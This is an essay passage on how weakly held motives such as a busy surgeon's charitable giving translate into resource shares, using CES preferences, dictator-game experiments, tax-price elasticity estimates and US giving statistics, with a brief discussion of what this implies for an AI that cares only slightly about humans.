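# How People Act on Weak Motives Alongside Dominant Goals, and What This Suggests About AI

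## The question and the terms it needs

People who organise their lives around one ambition usually still spend some money and time on things that matter to them far less. Suppose a surgeon earning $200,000 a year wants above all to run her department. She works seventy hours a week and settles almost every hard choice in favour of her career. She also gives $4,000 a year, two percent of her income, to a charity that treats children with malaria. She will never meet the children, and she could have spent the money on something that would help her career.

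Why does she give anything to charity? She could spend every dollar she gives on her career instead, so if her career takes priority whenever the two compete, it would seem that charity should get nothing. Perhaps she has run out of useful ways to spend money on her career. Perhaps she gives out of habit, or because someone asks her each December and she does not like to refuse. Any of these would explain this year's gift, but they lead to different predictions about what she would do if she became a thousand times richer, when two percent of her income would be $4 million a year.

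Her wish to help the children is a minor motive, meaning something a person or other agent cares about for its own sake, but much less than their main aims. If she gave only because the hospital board notices donors, she would have no minor motive to help children. The gifts would only be a way to advance her career, and they would stop when the board stopped looking. Her career is a dominant goal, meaning an aim that outranks the others in most decisions. The surgeon's $4,000 is an exception.

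### Weight and share

The weight of a motive is how strongly it counts in an agent's preferences, before considering costs and circumstances. The share is the fraction of the agent's money, time or other resources that the motive receives. An outsider can observe the share by reading someone's bank statements, but can't observe the weight that way or reliably infer it from the share. A person who gives two percent of her money to charity does not necessarily care about charity two percent as much as she cares about everything else.

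Suppose the surgeon cares about the children as much this year as last, but her hospital starts matching donations, so each dollar she gives now pays for two dollars of treatment. She might give more, because each dollar does more good, or less, because $2,000 now buys what $4,000 used to. In either case her share changes while her weight stays the same. Or suppose the volunteer who collects each December moves to another city and the surgeon forgets about the charity. Her share drops to zero even though she cares as much as ever.

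Weight and share can differ greatly. The surgeon would give up her career to save her daughter's life, so her daughter's survival has more weight than anything else in this example. But in a year when her daughter is healthy, she may spend nothing on it. A colleague who cares far more than she does about children with malaria, but who supports two elderly parents, may give the same two percent as the surgeon. So a positive weight does not guarantee a positive share, and two people who give equal shares may have different weights.

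Any claim about a share also has to name the resource being shared. If the surgeon has savings of $2 million, her two percent of income is only 0.2 percent of her wealth. If she volunteers for one Saturday a year, the charity gets about a quarter of one percent of her days. These shares can move in opposite directions, for instance when someone's investments grow while her salary stays flat, so saying that a share "stayed the same" is unclear without the resource.

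### Two senses of stability

The share of resources a motive receives can be stable over time, staying about the same from one period to the next. It can also be stable as resources grow, staying about the same when the agent has much more to allocate. Evidence for one kind of stability is weak evidence for the other. If a surgeon gives two percent of a steady salary for thirty years, we learn that her giving is very persistent, but almost nothing about what she would do with a fortune.

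Stability over time also depends on whose giving one measures. Suppose ten surgeons with equal incomes each give twenty percent of their income in one year out of ten and nothing in the other nine. If a different surgeon gives each year, the group steadily gives two percent of its income, but a clinic that depended on any one of them would receive nothing in nine years out of ten. The argument about AI concerns the single agent, and a steady group average is little evidence that a minor motive has a secure place in a single person's decisions.

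For growth, economists use the income elasticity of giving, which is the percentage change in giving when income rises by one percent. At an elasticity of 1, giving keeps pace with income and the share stays constant. Values a little below 1 look harmless over an ordinary career. At an elasticity of 0.8, a surgeon whose income doubles goes from two percent to about 1.7 percent, and she might not notice. The thousandfold case is another matter. If the elasticity is some constant *e*, then:

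new share = old share × 1000^(*e* − 1)

With *e* = 0.8, the surgeon's two percent falls to about 0.5 percent. With *e* = 0.5, it falls to about 0.06 percent, and if she keeps giving $4,000 (*e* = 0), it falls to 0.002 percent. With *e* = 1.2, it rises to about eight percent. Small differences in the elasticity, which is hard to estimate, therefore produce very large differences in the outcome. The formula also makes the strong assumption that the elasticity is the same across the whole range.

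The amount given can rise even as its share falls. With *e* = 0.8, the surgeon ends up giving about $1 million a year, roughly 250 times what she gave before. Whether this is good news depends on whether the children need a certain amount or a certain share.

### The dictator game and actual giving

One simple way to look for a small concern for others is to give someone money and see whether she shares any of it, as economists do in the dictator game. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) describes the game's typical form. The experimenter matches two people and picks one at random as the "dictator", who decides anonymously how to split a sum of money between them. A dictator who gives away €2 out of €10 has given a share of twenty percent. She cannot have been trying to earn a favour or avoid revenge, because the recipient does not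 know who she is and can only accept what she allocates.

The dictator game leaves out nearly everything that makes one real situation different from another. Experimenters like this because it gives them tight control and lets many laboratories run the same test. Researchers had published more than a hundred of these experiments over twenty-five years when Engel (2011) combined the results in a meta-study, *Dictator games*. Most of the researchers had to choose design details that they were not studying. These choices varied between experiments, so Engel could estimate the effect of each detail while controlling for the rest.

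One of these details is whether the dictator may take money from the other person as well as give it. Engel found no statistically significant effect of this option. Zhang and Ortmann reanalyzed the meta-study in 2014 and found it generally robust, but disagreed on this point. In their analysis, the option to take reduces giving by a statistically and economically significant amount. If they are right, the available options change how much people give to a stranger, although there is no obvious reason they should change how much people care about the stranger. Wang and Navarro-Martinez list other influences found in earlier experiments, including how anonymous the choice is, whether the dictator earned the money, and who receives it. The game measures the share people give under particular circumstances, which is not a direct measure of a motive's weight.

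In its bare form, it is also a poor guide to what the same people do elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, compared people's choices in several such games with their behaviour in the field and their own reports of past behaviour, and found that choices in the games explained both poorly. The two researchers also reviewed earlier studies and, according to Wang and Navarro-Martinez, found an average correlation of 0.14 between laboratory and field, with only 39.7 percent of the correlations statistically significant. A correlation of 0.14 means that behaviour in the laboratory accounts for roughly two percent of the variation in behaviour outside it.

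Two later findings make this less bleak. Wang and Navarro-Martinez suspected that the problem was missing context. Their participants played versions of the dictator game on one day and returned a few days later for unrelated tasks. After those tasks, each participant received €15, in notes and coins that allowed any donation in steps of ten cents, and left through a campus square where an assistant was collecting for a charity. Across three experiments, the researchers made the game more like the charity collection. They replaced the fellow student with a recipient in real need, had participants earn the money, and let giver and recipient meet face to face. The correlation between game and donation rose dramatically as they added these elements. A few weeks later, participants also got an email with a link to volunteering opportunities. The added elements did not improve the prediction of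 volunteering, which suggests that a game predicts the kind of giving it resembles.

The other finding is that single measurements are noisy. Navarro-Martínez and Wang tracked people's everyday helpful acts for fourteen days and had the same people play three different games on seven occasions. The more acts and rounds they added together, the better the games predicted behaviour. They conclude that the games capture an underlying disposition. This fits the distinction between weight and share rather well. A person may have a fairly settled concern for others, but any single decision will reflect it only faintly because so much else affects that decision.

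Even a perfectly predictive dictator game would not settle the surgeon's case. The dictator typically divides money that an experimenter has just given her, in a short session, with no career competing for it. She does not face the same decision every year for three decades, and no laboratory can make her a thousand times richer. Studying those conditions requires looking at actual giving, which is plentiful. Wang and Navarro-Martinez cite an estimate of $485 billion for the United States in 2021. But tax relief, reputation, social pressure and real concern for the recipient all influence the same donation, and the amount does not show how much each contributed. Donation records are therefore better for measuring how large a share people give and whether it lasts, while the game is better for finding out what influences that share.

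### Shard theory

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is less tidy than the surgeon's short list of weighted motives. On their account, a person's values are many partial influences on her decisions, learned from past rewards and activated by particular situations. They call each influence a shard. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, gives friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, her brain's reward centre activates. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, and this leaves her with a shard that influences her later decisions in similar contexts. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Pope likened human values to "negotiated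 coalitions" and contrasted them with a single final objective. He expects most systems built from deep learning, the method behind current AI, to fit the same description.

If this is right, weak values are not unusual. An agent that learned from many kinds of reward would have many partial concerns, some of them faint, and what happened to the faint ones would matter a good deal. A value that depends on a trigger can be suppressed by avoiding the trigger, as an example from the AXRP interview shows. Some people who want to stay fit keep Oreos out of sight. Pope pointed out that this would be pointless for someone who attached one fixed value to eating the biscuit and another to fitness, since she could weigh the two with the packet in front of her. Hiding the packet makes sense if seeing the biscuit activates an otherwise dormant desire, and if the influences active when she thinks more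 abstractly lead her to avoid seeing it. A weak concern for strangers could be suppressed in the same way. It might be strong in front of a person in need and absent the rest of the time, so an agent with other priorities could arrange never to meet anyone in need. The share would then depend on how often the trigger occurs and on who controls it.

Pope's remarks also give some grounds for hope. He said that people tend to value lots of different things, and that they care less about more of any one thing once they have plenty of it. An agent like that would have reason to devote resources to its lesser concerns as its resources grew. But he based this on shard theory and his intuitions about deep learning, and he acknowledged that the theory cannot rule out bad values, because some humans have them. He also used to think that an agent's shards would make every mutually beneficial trade with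 one another, which might secure a fixed portion for even a weak value. By the time of the interview, he thought this would take far too much computation, because the agent would have to predict all the situations in which each shard would become active. Shard theory is a conjecture about how values form, and in its current form it does not specify how large a share a weak value would receive.

Some writers on AI point out that people are at least slightly kind, and infer that an AI which came out of training caring only a little about humans would still reserve a small, stable part of its resources for them. This argument moves from a weight, how much the AI cares about humans, to a share, the part of its resources it reserves for them. It requires the share to stay stable both over time and as the AI's resources grow far beyond what any person has ever owned.

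## How the weight of a motive becomes a share of resources

Suppose the surgeon's concern for the children has a weight of 0.01 and her career has the other 0.99. The share of her money that the children get depends on the kind of preferences she has, as well as on these weights. With one kind, they get one percent, the same as the weight. With other kinds, none of them strange, they get nine percent, a hundredth of one percent, or nothing.

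### Linear preferences

Let *x* be the dollars she spends on her career, *y* the dollars she spends on the children, *m* the total, and *w* the weight of the minor motive. The simplest assumption is that every dollar counts for as much as the one before:

satisfaction = (1 − *w*)·*x* + *w*·*y*

With *w* = 0.01, she loses 0.99 units of satisfaction and gains 0.01 for each dollar she moves from career to children. The trade-off is the same for every dollar, so she never moves any. The result is a corner solution, in which one aim receives everything and the others nothing. Raising the children's weight would not change the allocation until it passed one half, at which point they would get everything.

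So far, a dollar buys as much for the children as it does for her career, but that can change. Let *p* be the price of giving, the amount a donor gives up for each dollar that reaches the recipient. If her hospital matches donations one for one, *p* is 50 cents. With linear preferences, she gives only when *p* falls below *w*/(1 − *w*), which is about one cent here, and then she gives all she has. At any higher price she gives nothing, so her spending is the same as that of someone who does not care about the children.

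### Constant elasticity of substitution

Most aims do not work like this. The surgeon's first $1,000 of career spending might pay for a conference where she meets the people who appoint department heads, while her hundredth $1,000 buys very little. Economists often describe such preferences with a formula that has constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

satisfaction = [(1 − *w*)·*x*^ρ + *w*·*y*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

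Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how readily an agent gives up one aim for another when their relative cost changes. At equal prices, the surgeon has found her best division when the last dollar spent on each aim adds the same amount. If it did not, she could gain by moving a dollar. Setting the two amounts equal gives:

*w*·*y*^(ρ − 1) = (1 − *w*)·*x*^(ρ − 1), and therefore *y*/*x* = (*w*/(1 − *w*))^σ

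Since *x* and *y* add up to *m*, the minor motive's share is:

share = *w*^σ / (*w*^σ + (1 − *w*)^σ)

For a weight of 0.01, the share depends on σ as follows:

| σ | Share of the minor motive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% |
| grows without limit | approaches 0 |

The weights are in the ratio 1 to 99, and the formula raises that ratio to the power σ. At σ = 2 it becomes 1 to 9,801, and at σ = 0.5 about 1 to 10. As σ falls towards zero, the share approaches one half for any positive weight, because the agent comes to want the two things in equal amounts and has no use for more of one without the other. Economists call preferences at this extreme Leontief, and at the other extreme, where preferences are linear, they call the two things perfect substitutes.

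The share of a motive with a large weight is much less sensitive to σ. At a weight of 0.4, the share falls from 45 to 31 percent as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. Over the same range, a motive with a weight of 0.01 loses about 99.9 percent of its share. Even if we know that a motive is weak but real, we therefore know very little about its share unless we also know σ.

The weight also depends on what counts as one unit. In the table, one unit of each thing is the amount one dollar buys. If we counted treatments instead of dollars, the surgeon's *w* and the price per unit would both change, but she would still write a cheque for the same amount.

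### Two ways wealth can change the share

The total *m* does not appear in the CES share formula, so a surgeon with CES preferences gives the same share whether she has $200,000 or $200 million. Anyone who uses the formula therefore assumes that the share stays the same as resources grow. Other preferences are just as easy to write down and have very different consequences.

Suppose first that her career spending never loses its value but that her concern for the children does taper off:

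satisfaction = *x* + *a*·ln(*y*)

The last dollar given to the children adds *a*/*y*, and a dollar spent on her career always adds 1, so she gives until *y* = *a*. If *a* is $4,000, she gives two percent out of $200,000. Out of $200 million she still gives $4,000, or 0.002 percent. The share is *a*/*m*, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, even though she cares about the children just as much.

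Now reverse the roles:

satisfaction = ln(*x*) + *b*·*y*

Once she has spent *x* dollars on her career, another dollar there adds 1/*x*, while a dollar for the children always adds *b*. She therefore spends the first 1/*b* dollars on her career and gives the rest to the children. If 1/*b* is $196,000, she gives nothing out of $190,000, again gives $4,000 out of $200,000, and gives more than $199.8 million, or 99.9 percent, out of $200 million. Her dominant goal is satiable in effect, because after $196,000 another dollar for her career adds less than a dollar for the children, even though her concern for them is faint.

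This year's accounts would be the same in both cases. The cases differ in how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as each aim receives more. Suppose that value falls in proportion to *x*^(−*r*) for the career and *y*^(−*q*) for the children, where *x* and *y* are the amounts spent on each. As long as the career takes nearly all the money, the income elasticity of giving is then about *r*/*q*. The share going to the children holds steady only if *r* and *q* are equal, as the CES formula assumes. If the value of an extra dollar falls a little more slowly for the career, say with *r*/*q* = 0.8, the children's share shrinks as she gets richer. A motive's weakness doesn't make one of these patterns more likely than another, so the evidence has to come from the measured income elasticity of giving.

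### What people's preferences look like in the laboratory

Researchers can estimate a person's weight and σ by varying the price of giving and observing her choices. Andreoni and Miller did this in *Giving According to GARP* (2002) with 176 students from economics courses. In their version of the dictator game, each student divided 40 to 100 tokens between herself and an anonymous other student. A token might be worth three points to the dictator and one to the recipient, or the other way round, and each point was worth ten cents. Most students made eight such choices, and the last group made eleven. The experimenters then picked one choice at random and paid it out.

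Estimating a weight makes sense only if people choose consistently. The title refers to a test of consistency, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, someone who picks A when she could have had B should not pick B on another occasion when A would have left her with money to spare. Eighteen students violated this or a related axiom, but only three did so by more than a small margin. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 percent failed the eight-choice test.

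The students gave more when giving was cheaper. They passed on 20 percent of their tokens on average when giving up three points gave the recipient one, and 32 percent when giving up one point gave the recipient three. Under CES preferences, people spend more on giving as it gets cheaper only if σ is above 1, and these two averages correspond to a σ of about 1.3.

Few students behaved like the average, though. Forty, or 23 percent, kept everything every time. Another 14 percent always equalised the payoffs, as people with Leontief preferences would, and 6 percent gave the tokens to whoever could get the most out of them. Andreoni and Miller grouped the remaining students by the closest of these patterns, then estimated CES preferences for each group. The last column below applies the share formula to their estimates.

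| Closest pattern | Weight on the other person | σ | Share given at equal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.24 | 2.6 | 5% |
| Equalise payoffs | 0.35 | 0.7 | 38% |
| Maximise the total | 0.42 | 3.0 | 28% |

The students who leaned towards equal payoffs gave more than those who leaned towards the largest total, even though they put less weight on the other person. The nearly selfish students are the most interesting case for minor motives. They put a weight of 0.24 on the other person but gave only 5 percent. With the same weight and the σ of the students who leaned towards equal payoffs, they would have given about 30 percent.

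Andreoni and Miller could not offer very low prices of giving. At best, a student could give up one point to provide the other person with four, and they acknowledge that someone they class as perfectly selfish might have responded to a wider range of prices. A student with linear preferences who put a weight of 0.01 on the other person's payoff would have given nothing until each point given up provided about a hundred. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment how many of the forty had no concern for the other person and how many had a concern too small to make them give at the prices offered.

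The 34 students in the last session also made some extra choices in which they could lower both their own payment and the other person's. Eight of them did so at least once, mostly when the other person stood to get much more than they did. The CES formula can't account for this, because in it a larger payment to the other person never makes an outcome worse.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, made estimates for individuals rather than groups. They replaced the paper form with a graph on a computer screen, where 76 Berkeley undergraduates clicked on the division they wanted along a line. The slope of the line set the price of giving and changed at random over fifty rounds. Twenty of the students were perfectly selfish. After the selfish and the least consistent were set aside, 45 people remained, and their preferences varied widely. Estimates of σ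 ran from 0.06 to 118, with a median of about 1.2. Twenty-four of the 45 leaned towards a larger total, sixteen towards equal payoffs, and five were close to σ = 1.

Some individual estimates show the gap between weight and share even better than the surgeon example. Two students had similar weights on the other person, 0.34 and 0.35, but at equal prices the first would give 47 percent and the second 19 percent, because their values of σ were 0.16 and 2.4. A third student had a weight of only 0.007 but, with a σ of 0.26, would still give 21 percent. These weights depend on the CES formula being right for each student, and a slightly different formula could change very small weights a lot. The shares are closer to what the students actually did.

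The published version, *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007), adds choices involving three people, to separate how someone trades her own payoff against others' from how she trades one stranger's payoff against another's. The mix of types also looks different outside Berkeley. *The Distributional Preferences of Americans* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2014) reports a similar experiment on members of the American Life Panel, in which about as many people focused on equality as on the total payoff.

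### Why the price elasticity of giving roughly measures σ

Students who divide an experimenter's tokens often give away a fifth of them, a much larger share than most donors give of their own income. Economists mostly rely on taxes to estimate σ for a small share of real money. An American who itemizes deductions, listing certain expenses on her tax return instead of claiming a flat standard deduction, pays no income tax on what she donates. Bakija (2013), in *Tax Policy and Philanthropy*, gives the example of someone who pays 39.6 percent on her last dollar of income. Her price of giving is about 60 cents, the amount of other spending she gives up to donate a dollar.

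The price elasticity of giving is the percentage change in what charities receive when this price rises by one percent. For someone with CES preferences who spends a share *s* on giving, it is:

price elasticity = −[(1 − *s*)·σ + *s*]

With a share of two percent and a σ of 1.4, the price elasticity of giving is −1.39. When the share is small, a change in the price of giving barely affects how much money the donor has for everything else, so nearly all of her response is substitution and the elasticity is close to −σ.

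This also determines how the surgeon responds when her hospital starts matching donations, which lowers her price of getting a dollar to the charity to 50 cents. If her σ is 1.5, her own spending on the charity rises from $4,000 to about $5,600. If it is 0.5, her spending falls to about $2,800, but the children still receive more than before because of the match. If it is 1, her spending stays at $4,000.

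### What the estimates are

*Do Tax Incentives Affect Charitable Contributions?* (Duquette 2013) cites Peloza and Steel's survey of 70 studies, in which estimates of the price elasticity of giving range from 0 to −7, with a median of about −1.2. Duquette's own estimate is near −4. He compared what charities in different American states received after the 1986 tax reform, which raised the price of giving more in some states than in others. The response came mainly from upper-income donors and was strongest for health charities. Churches are largely missing from his data because they do not have to file the form he used. Bakija prefers an estimate of −1.4, which he and Heim obtained by following about 60,000 mostly high-income taxpayers between 1979 and 2006. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1 to −1.8.

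The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 nearly doubled the standard deduction. Roughly 20 percent of American taxpayers then stopped itemizing and lost their federal tax incentive to give. In *Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving*, Han, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2024) compared people whom the law should have pushed out of itemizing with people it should not have affected, using a household survey that also records giving by people who don't itemize. They estimate that giving fell by $880 for each taxpayer who actually switched. The lasting price elasticity was −0.6 for the average donor and more negative than −2 for the donors they expected to respond most. Giving to religious congregations hardly changed, and much of the drop was in giving to organizations that help people in need.

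Averages from experiments fall within the range of the tax estimates. *Individual-level Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Kariv, List and colleagues, 2023) reports an average elasticity of −1.22 from field experiments, with large differences between people. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combines 151 estimates from 33 experimental studies and reports an average of −1.25. A July 2026 revision uses 137 estimates from 26 papers and reports −1.75. Half a point is a large change for a pooled average between drafts, so I would not rely on either figure.

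Taking each estimate at face value as −σ, the share formula gives the following shares for a motive with a weight of 0.01:

| Estimate | Price elasticity | Implied share |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, average donor | −0.6 | 6% |
| Kariv and colleagues | −1.22 | 0.4% |
| Bakija, with Heim | −1.4 | 0.16% |
| Clochard and colleagues, revised | −1.75 | 0.03% |
| Duquette | −4 | 0.000001% |

The first share is more than five million times the last. Most of the estimates fall between −0.5 and −2, and even within that range the implied share varies nearly a thousandfold.

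### Why these numbers are hard to read as σ

Some of the apparent response to a tax change is only a change in when people give. Congress passed the 2017 law in December, and it took effect in January. A donor who saw this coming could make her 2018 gift a few weeks early and still deduct it. Giving then jumps in one year and drops in the next, and anyone who simply compares the two years will count a rescheduled gift as a lost one. Han and his co-authors attributed about 20 percent of the measured drop to this shift in timing. Earlier researchers disagreed about how large the effect was. Using data mostly from the 1980s, Randolph concluded in 1995 that timing explained most of the response, and he estimated a lasting elasticity of about −0.5. Auten, Sieg and Clotfelter used similar data in 2002 and got lasting elasticities between −0.79 and −1.26.

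Income also makes the effect of price hard to isolate, because tax rates depend on it. Bakija's example is Americans with incomes above $500,000. For them, the price of giving a dollar rose from about 44 cents in the 1970s to 66 cents between 1988 and 2007, and their giving fell from 8.2 to 5.1 percent of disposable income. This suggests an elasticity of −0.76. But the group's average income also grew by 70 percent between 1970 and 2007, and if richer people tend to give larger shares, that growth hid part of the price's effect. Bakija thinks a correction could easily bring the elasticity to −0.9 or −1. He trusts comparisons between states more, since people with the same income face different prices depending on where they live.

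A donor also has to know the price before she can respond to it. *Information Processing Costs in Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving* cites a survey in which almost half of eligible taxpayers did not know that the deduction existed, so we can't infer their σ from their failure to respond. Donors who do know may have views on where their taxes go. Karol, Listo and Uler (2025), in *The Tax-Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving and the Allocation of Tax Revenues*, argue that people donate more when the tax would otherwise fund something far from their priorities. A donor's elasticity is closer to zero when she approves more of what the tax pays for.

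The evidence that fits the CES formula worst comes from British tax returns. *More Giving or More Givers?* finds that people who already gave barely changed their amounts after a tax reform, with an elasticity of −0.2, while the effect of people starting or stopping was −0.8. Under CES preferences nobody starts or stops, because any positive weight gets a positive share at any price. Real people evidently do give nothing at some prices, perhaps because a very small gift isn't worth the effort. If so, a weak motive may get nothing even when σ is low.

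### Warm glow

Besides caring a little about what happens to the children, the surgeon may enjoy giving. Economists call this warm glow, a term associated with Andreoni's work from 1990 onwards. Bakija describes such a donor as giving until the last dollar brings her exactly a dollar's worth of good feeling. Suppose another $1 gift would be worth 75 cents to her in warm glow and $1 to the recipient. Together they would gain $1.75 from it, but she doesn't make the gift because she doesn't count the recipient's dollar when deciding.

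If a foundation unexpectedly gave the clinic $4,000, the surgeon's response would help tell the motives apart. If she cares only about how much help the children get, she can now spend some of her own gift on something else. If she gives for the warm glow, the foundation's money is no substitute for her own giving, and she gives as much as before. The laboratory estimates of weight and σ leave out warm glow because, as Korenok notes, Andreoni and Miller fitted a purely altruistic function, in which only the two final payoffs matter.

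Matching donations offer some evidence that people attend to the size of their own gift. In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Karlan and List wrote to more than 50,000 previous donors to a non-profit organization. Offering a match raised donations, but a three-to-one match worked no better than a one-to-one match, even though it cut the price of getting a dollar to the charity from 50 to 25 cents. Donors with a σ of 1 would behave this way, but so would donors who thought about the size of their cheque and not about what it bought.

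The December version of the meta-analysis by Clochard and colleagues offers similar evidence. A rebate that returns half of a gift and a match that doubles it set the same price of giving, so in theory they should have the same effect. The price elasticities of what charities received were −0.87 for rebates and −1.98 for matches. If people choose the size of their cheque in the same way under both schemes, the elasticity should be larger in magnitude by exactly 1 under a match, because the charity receives the added money as well as the cheque. The actual gap is 1.11, but confusion about how rebates work could produce a similar gap, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

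How an agent's giving changes as it grows richer depends partly on whether it cares about results or about the warm glow of having given. One surgeon's money barely changes the number of children with malaria, so if she cares about results, her thousandth dollar does about as much good as her first. That resembles ln(*x*) + *b*·*y*, in which a rich enough donor gives away nearly everything. If she cares about having given, a modest cheque may satisfy her, as in *x* + *a*·ln(*y*), and the share she gives would shrink as her fortune grew. If her satisfaction came from giving two percent, the share would stay the same.

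## How steady charitable giving is from year to year

According to Nonprofit Quarterly, total giving in the United States has stayed around 2 percent of gross domestic product for five decades, and giving by individuals has generally stayed near 2 percent of disposable income, or income after tax. The economist John List told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that giving had grown since the 1970s mainly because incomes had grown, not because donors had decided to give a larger share.

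Like the ten surgeons who took turns giving, a country can give two percent every year even if none of the people in it do. A steady national rate therefore doesn't prove that a weak motive can hold its place for half a century.

### The national share

Individuals in the United States gave an estimated $394.2 billion in 2025, according to *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), Giving USA's announcement of its latest annual report on American donations. Individual giving peaked at 2.4 percent of disposable income in 2000 and again in 2005, fell to 1.7 percent in 2023, and has hardly changed since (Uchida, *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends*, 2026).

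The share of disposable income that people give has varied, but it has not drifted towards zero. The drop from 2.4 to 1.7 percent reduced it by nearly 30 percent. At the old rate, individuals would have given roughly $160 billion more in 2025. The earlier rise was faster, because the share in 1995 was about as low as it is now and must have climbed by some 40 percent in the next five years. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, household giving was also 2.4 percent of disposable income in the 1960s.

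Total giving as a percentage of GDP looks steadier, but it includes money from foundations, companies and estates. In Uchida's figures, individuals supplied 80 percent of all donations in the late 1980s and 64 percent in 2025, while foundations' share rose from 7 to 18 percent. Private foundations must spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year to keep their tax-exempt status, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). Some of the steadiness therefore comes from a legal rule and from gifts that people made long ago, which are weak evidence of how much donors care today.

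### Where the estimates come from

Giving USA publishes its first figure for a year before the final tax data are available. Researchers at Indiana University estimate the missing data with statistical models that use tax records, economic indicators and demographics, and they usually finalize the figure two or three years later. In *Estimating Charitable Deductions in Giving USA*, Deb, Wilhelm and colleagues (2003) describe the model that one edition used to estimate the deductions people would claim for 2001. They compared it with earlier models on data from the 1990s and concluded that the three most recent models would all have performed well.

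Still, a model that predicts giving from its past relationship with the economy will tend to miss a sudden change in that relationship, so the newest figures may look steadier than giving really was. Later revisions can also change the apparent trend. Axios' *Americans are giving to charity at lowest level in nearly 3 decades* (2023) reported that the share had fallen to 1.7 percent in 2022, the lowest since 1995. In Uchida's account, three years later, the share fell to 1.7 percent in 2023, probably because revised data had raised the figure for 2022. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point between neighbouring years don't mean much.

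The estimates also cover only gifts to charitable organizations in the United States, so they leave out money handed to a stranger in the street. Giving USA's *FAQ Categories* lists membership dues, the gross proceeds of special events and some crowdfunding among the other exclusions. Bequests are counted separately, at $62.19 billion, so a gift left to a hospital in a will adds nothing to the 1.7 percent.

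### Recessions and other shocks

PG Calc, a company that serves fundraisers, says in its commentary *Has the “Great Wealth Transfer” Finally Begun?* that giving dropped significantly after the recession of 2008–09 and took several years to recover. Because incomes also fall in a recession, people can give less without giving a smaller share of their income.

In 2018, individual giving fell by 1.1 percent before inflation, from $295 billion to $292 billion. An Associated Press report in America Magazine (2019) called this the biggest drop since the Great Recession, nearly a decade earlier, and attributed it partly to the new tax law. Few individual donors can have been as consistent as the total was over those years.

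Giving varied more during the pandemic years. Total giving reached a record in 2021, as people responded to the emergency and the stock market did well. In 2022 stocks slumped, prices rose, and individuals gave $319 billion, which The Conversation calculated was 13.4 percent less than in 2021 after adjusting for inflation. The share of income people gave also fell that year, if Axios' figures are right. So a shock can change both the amount and the share of income people give within a year or two. It can also increase giving when it makes other people's needs more visible.

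### Fewer donors behind the total

The share of American households that gave to charity fell from 66.2 percent in 2000 to 49.6 percent in 2018, according to the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *The Giving Environment*. Households began to drop religious giving before the 2008–09 recession and secular giving after it. CBS News reported that secular giving had not recovered, with 42 percent of households giving to secular causes in 2018. Changes in income, wealth and home values explain only a third of the overall decline up to 2016. A later study from the same school, using a somewhat different sample, found a further fall from 50.9 percent in 2018 to 46.9 percent in 2020.

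Some of the people who stopped giving may want the recipients to get help as much as before, but think others should provide it. *Wise Giving Wednesday* (2026), a post from the charity monitor Give.org, cites a survey of former donors with household incomes above $70,000, in which 59 percent agreed that people with significantly more money should give instead of them.

Not every survey shows a decline. *Charity*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the Survey of Consumer Finances, which asks about gifts of $500 or more. About 47 percent of households reported giving that much in both 1991 and 2021. This is compatible with the decline found elsewhere if the households that stopped giving had mostly given less than $500 a year. If the survey kept the same $500 threshold throughout, inflation had halved its real value by 2021, and the steady percentage would hide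 some decline. *Charity* also finds that the fraction of households volunteering fell from 34 to 26 percent after 2005.

More recent figures show the same pattern. The Fundraising Effectiveness Project, which tracks fundraising data, estimates that the amount donated rose 6.6 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while the number of donors fell 1.6 percent. The number of people giving $100 or less fell 4.2 percent. In July 2025 Congress extended a charitable tax deduction to nearly all taxpayers, starting in 2026. The lead analyst of the Giving USA report expects this to lead more people to make modest gifts.

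The total has held up because larger donors have given more. Duquette (2021), in *The Evolving Distribution of Giving in the United States*, used tax returns to show that the biggest donors' share of household giving rose sharply between 1960 and 2012. In 2025, gifts of at least $600 million totaled $19.22 billion, or about 5 percent of individual giving. The national share can therefore be the same in two years even if quite different groups of people gave the money.

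### The same Americans over eight waves

A survey that returns to the same people can show whether those who give one year also give the next, which yearly totals can't. In *Dynamics of American giving*, Rooney, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues (2021) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which now interviews the same American families every two years. They looked at gifts in the eight even-numbered years from 2000 to 2014, for nine purposes such as basic needs, health and education, and treated religious congregations separately.

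The sample was 6,425 people. The introduction to the published article gives 6,245, which is almost certainly a misprint, since the manuscript and the article's methods section and regression table all give 6,425.

In the manuscript, 87 percent of people gave at least once in the eight years, although only 61 percent gave in 2006, the year the researchers used for comparison. Half gave in six or more years. Of the 39 percent who gave nothing in 2006, nearly two thirds gave in some other year, so a survey covering only 2006 would have wrongly counted them as non-donors.

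To see how much of this on-and-off giving is chance, we can compare the results with two imaginary countries in which 61 percent of people give each year. In one, the same people give every year. In the other, everyone has a 61 percent chance of giving each year, whatever they did before.

| Years with a gift, out of eight | Same people every time | Equal chance each year | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
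| None | 39% | less than 0.1% | 13% |
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 4% | 15% |
| 3 to 5 | 0% | 62% | 22% |
| 6 to 8 | 61% | 34% | 50% |

Americans fall between the two imaginary countries. Far more people never give, or nearly always give, than would if everyone had the same chance of giving each year, so people do differ in a lasting way. This fits the underlying disposition that Navarro-Martínez and Wang found when they added up many small helpful acts. But 37 percent of people gave in one to five of the eight years, which nobody does in the first imaginary country.

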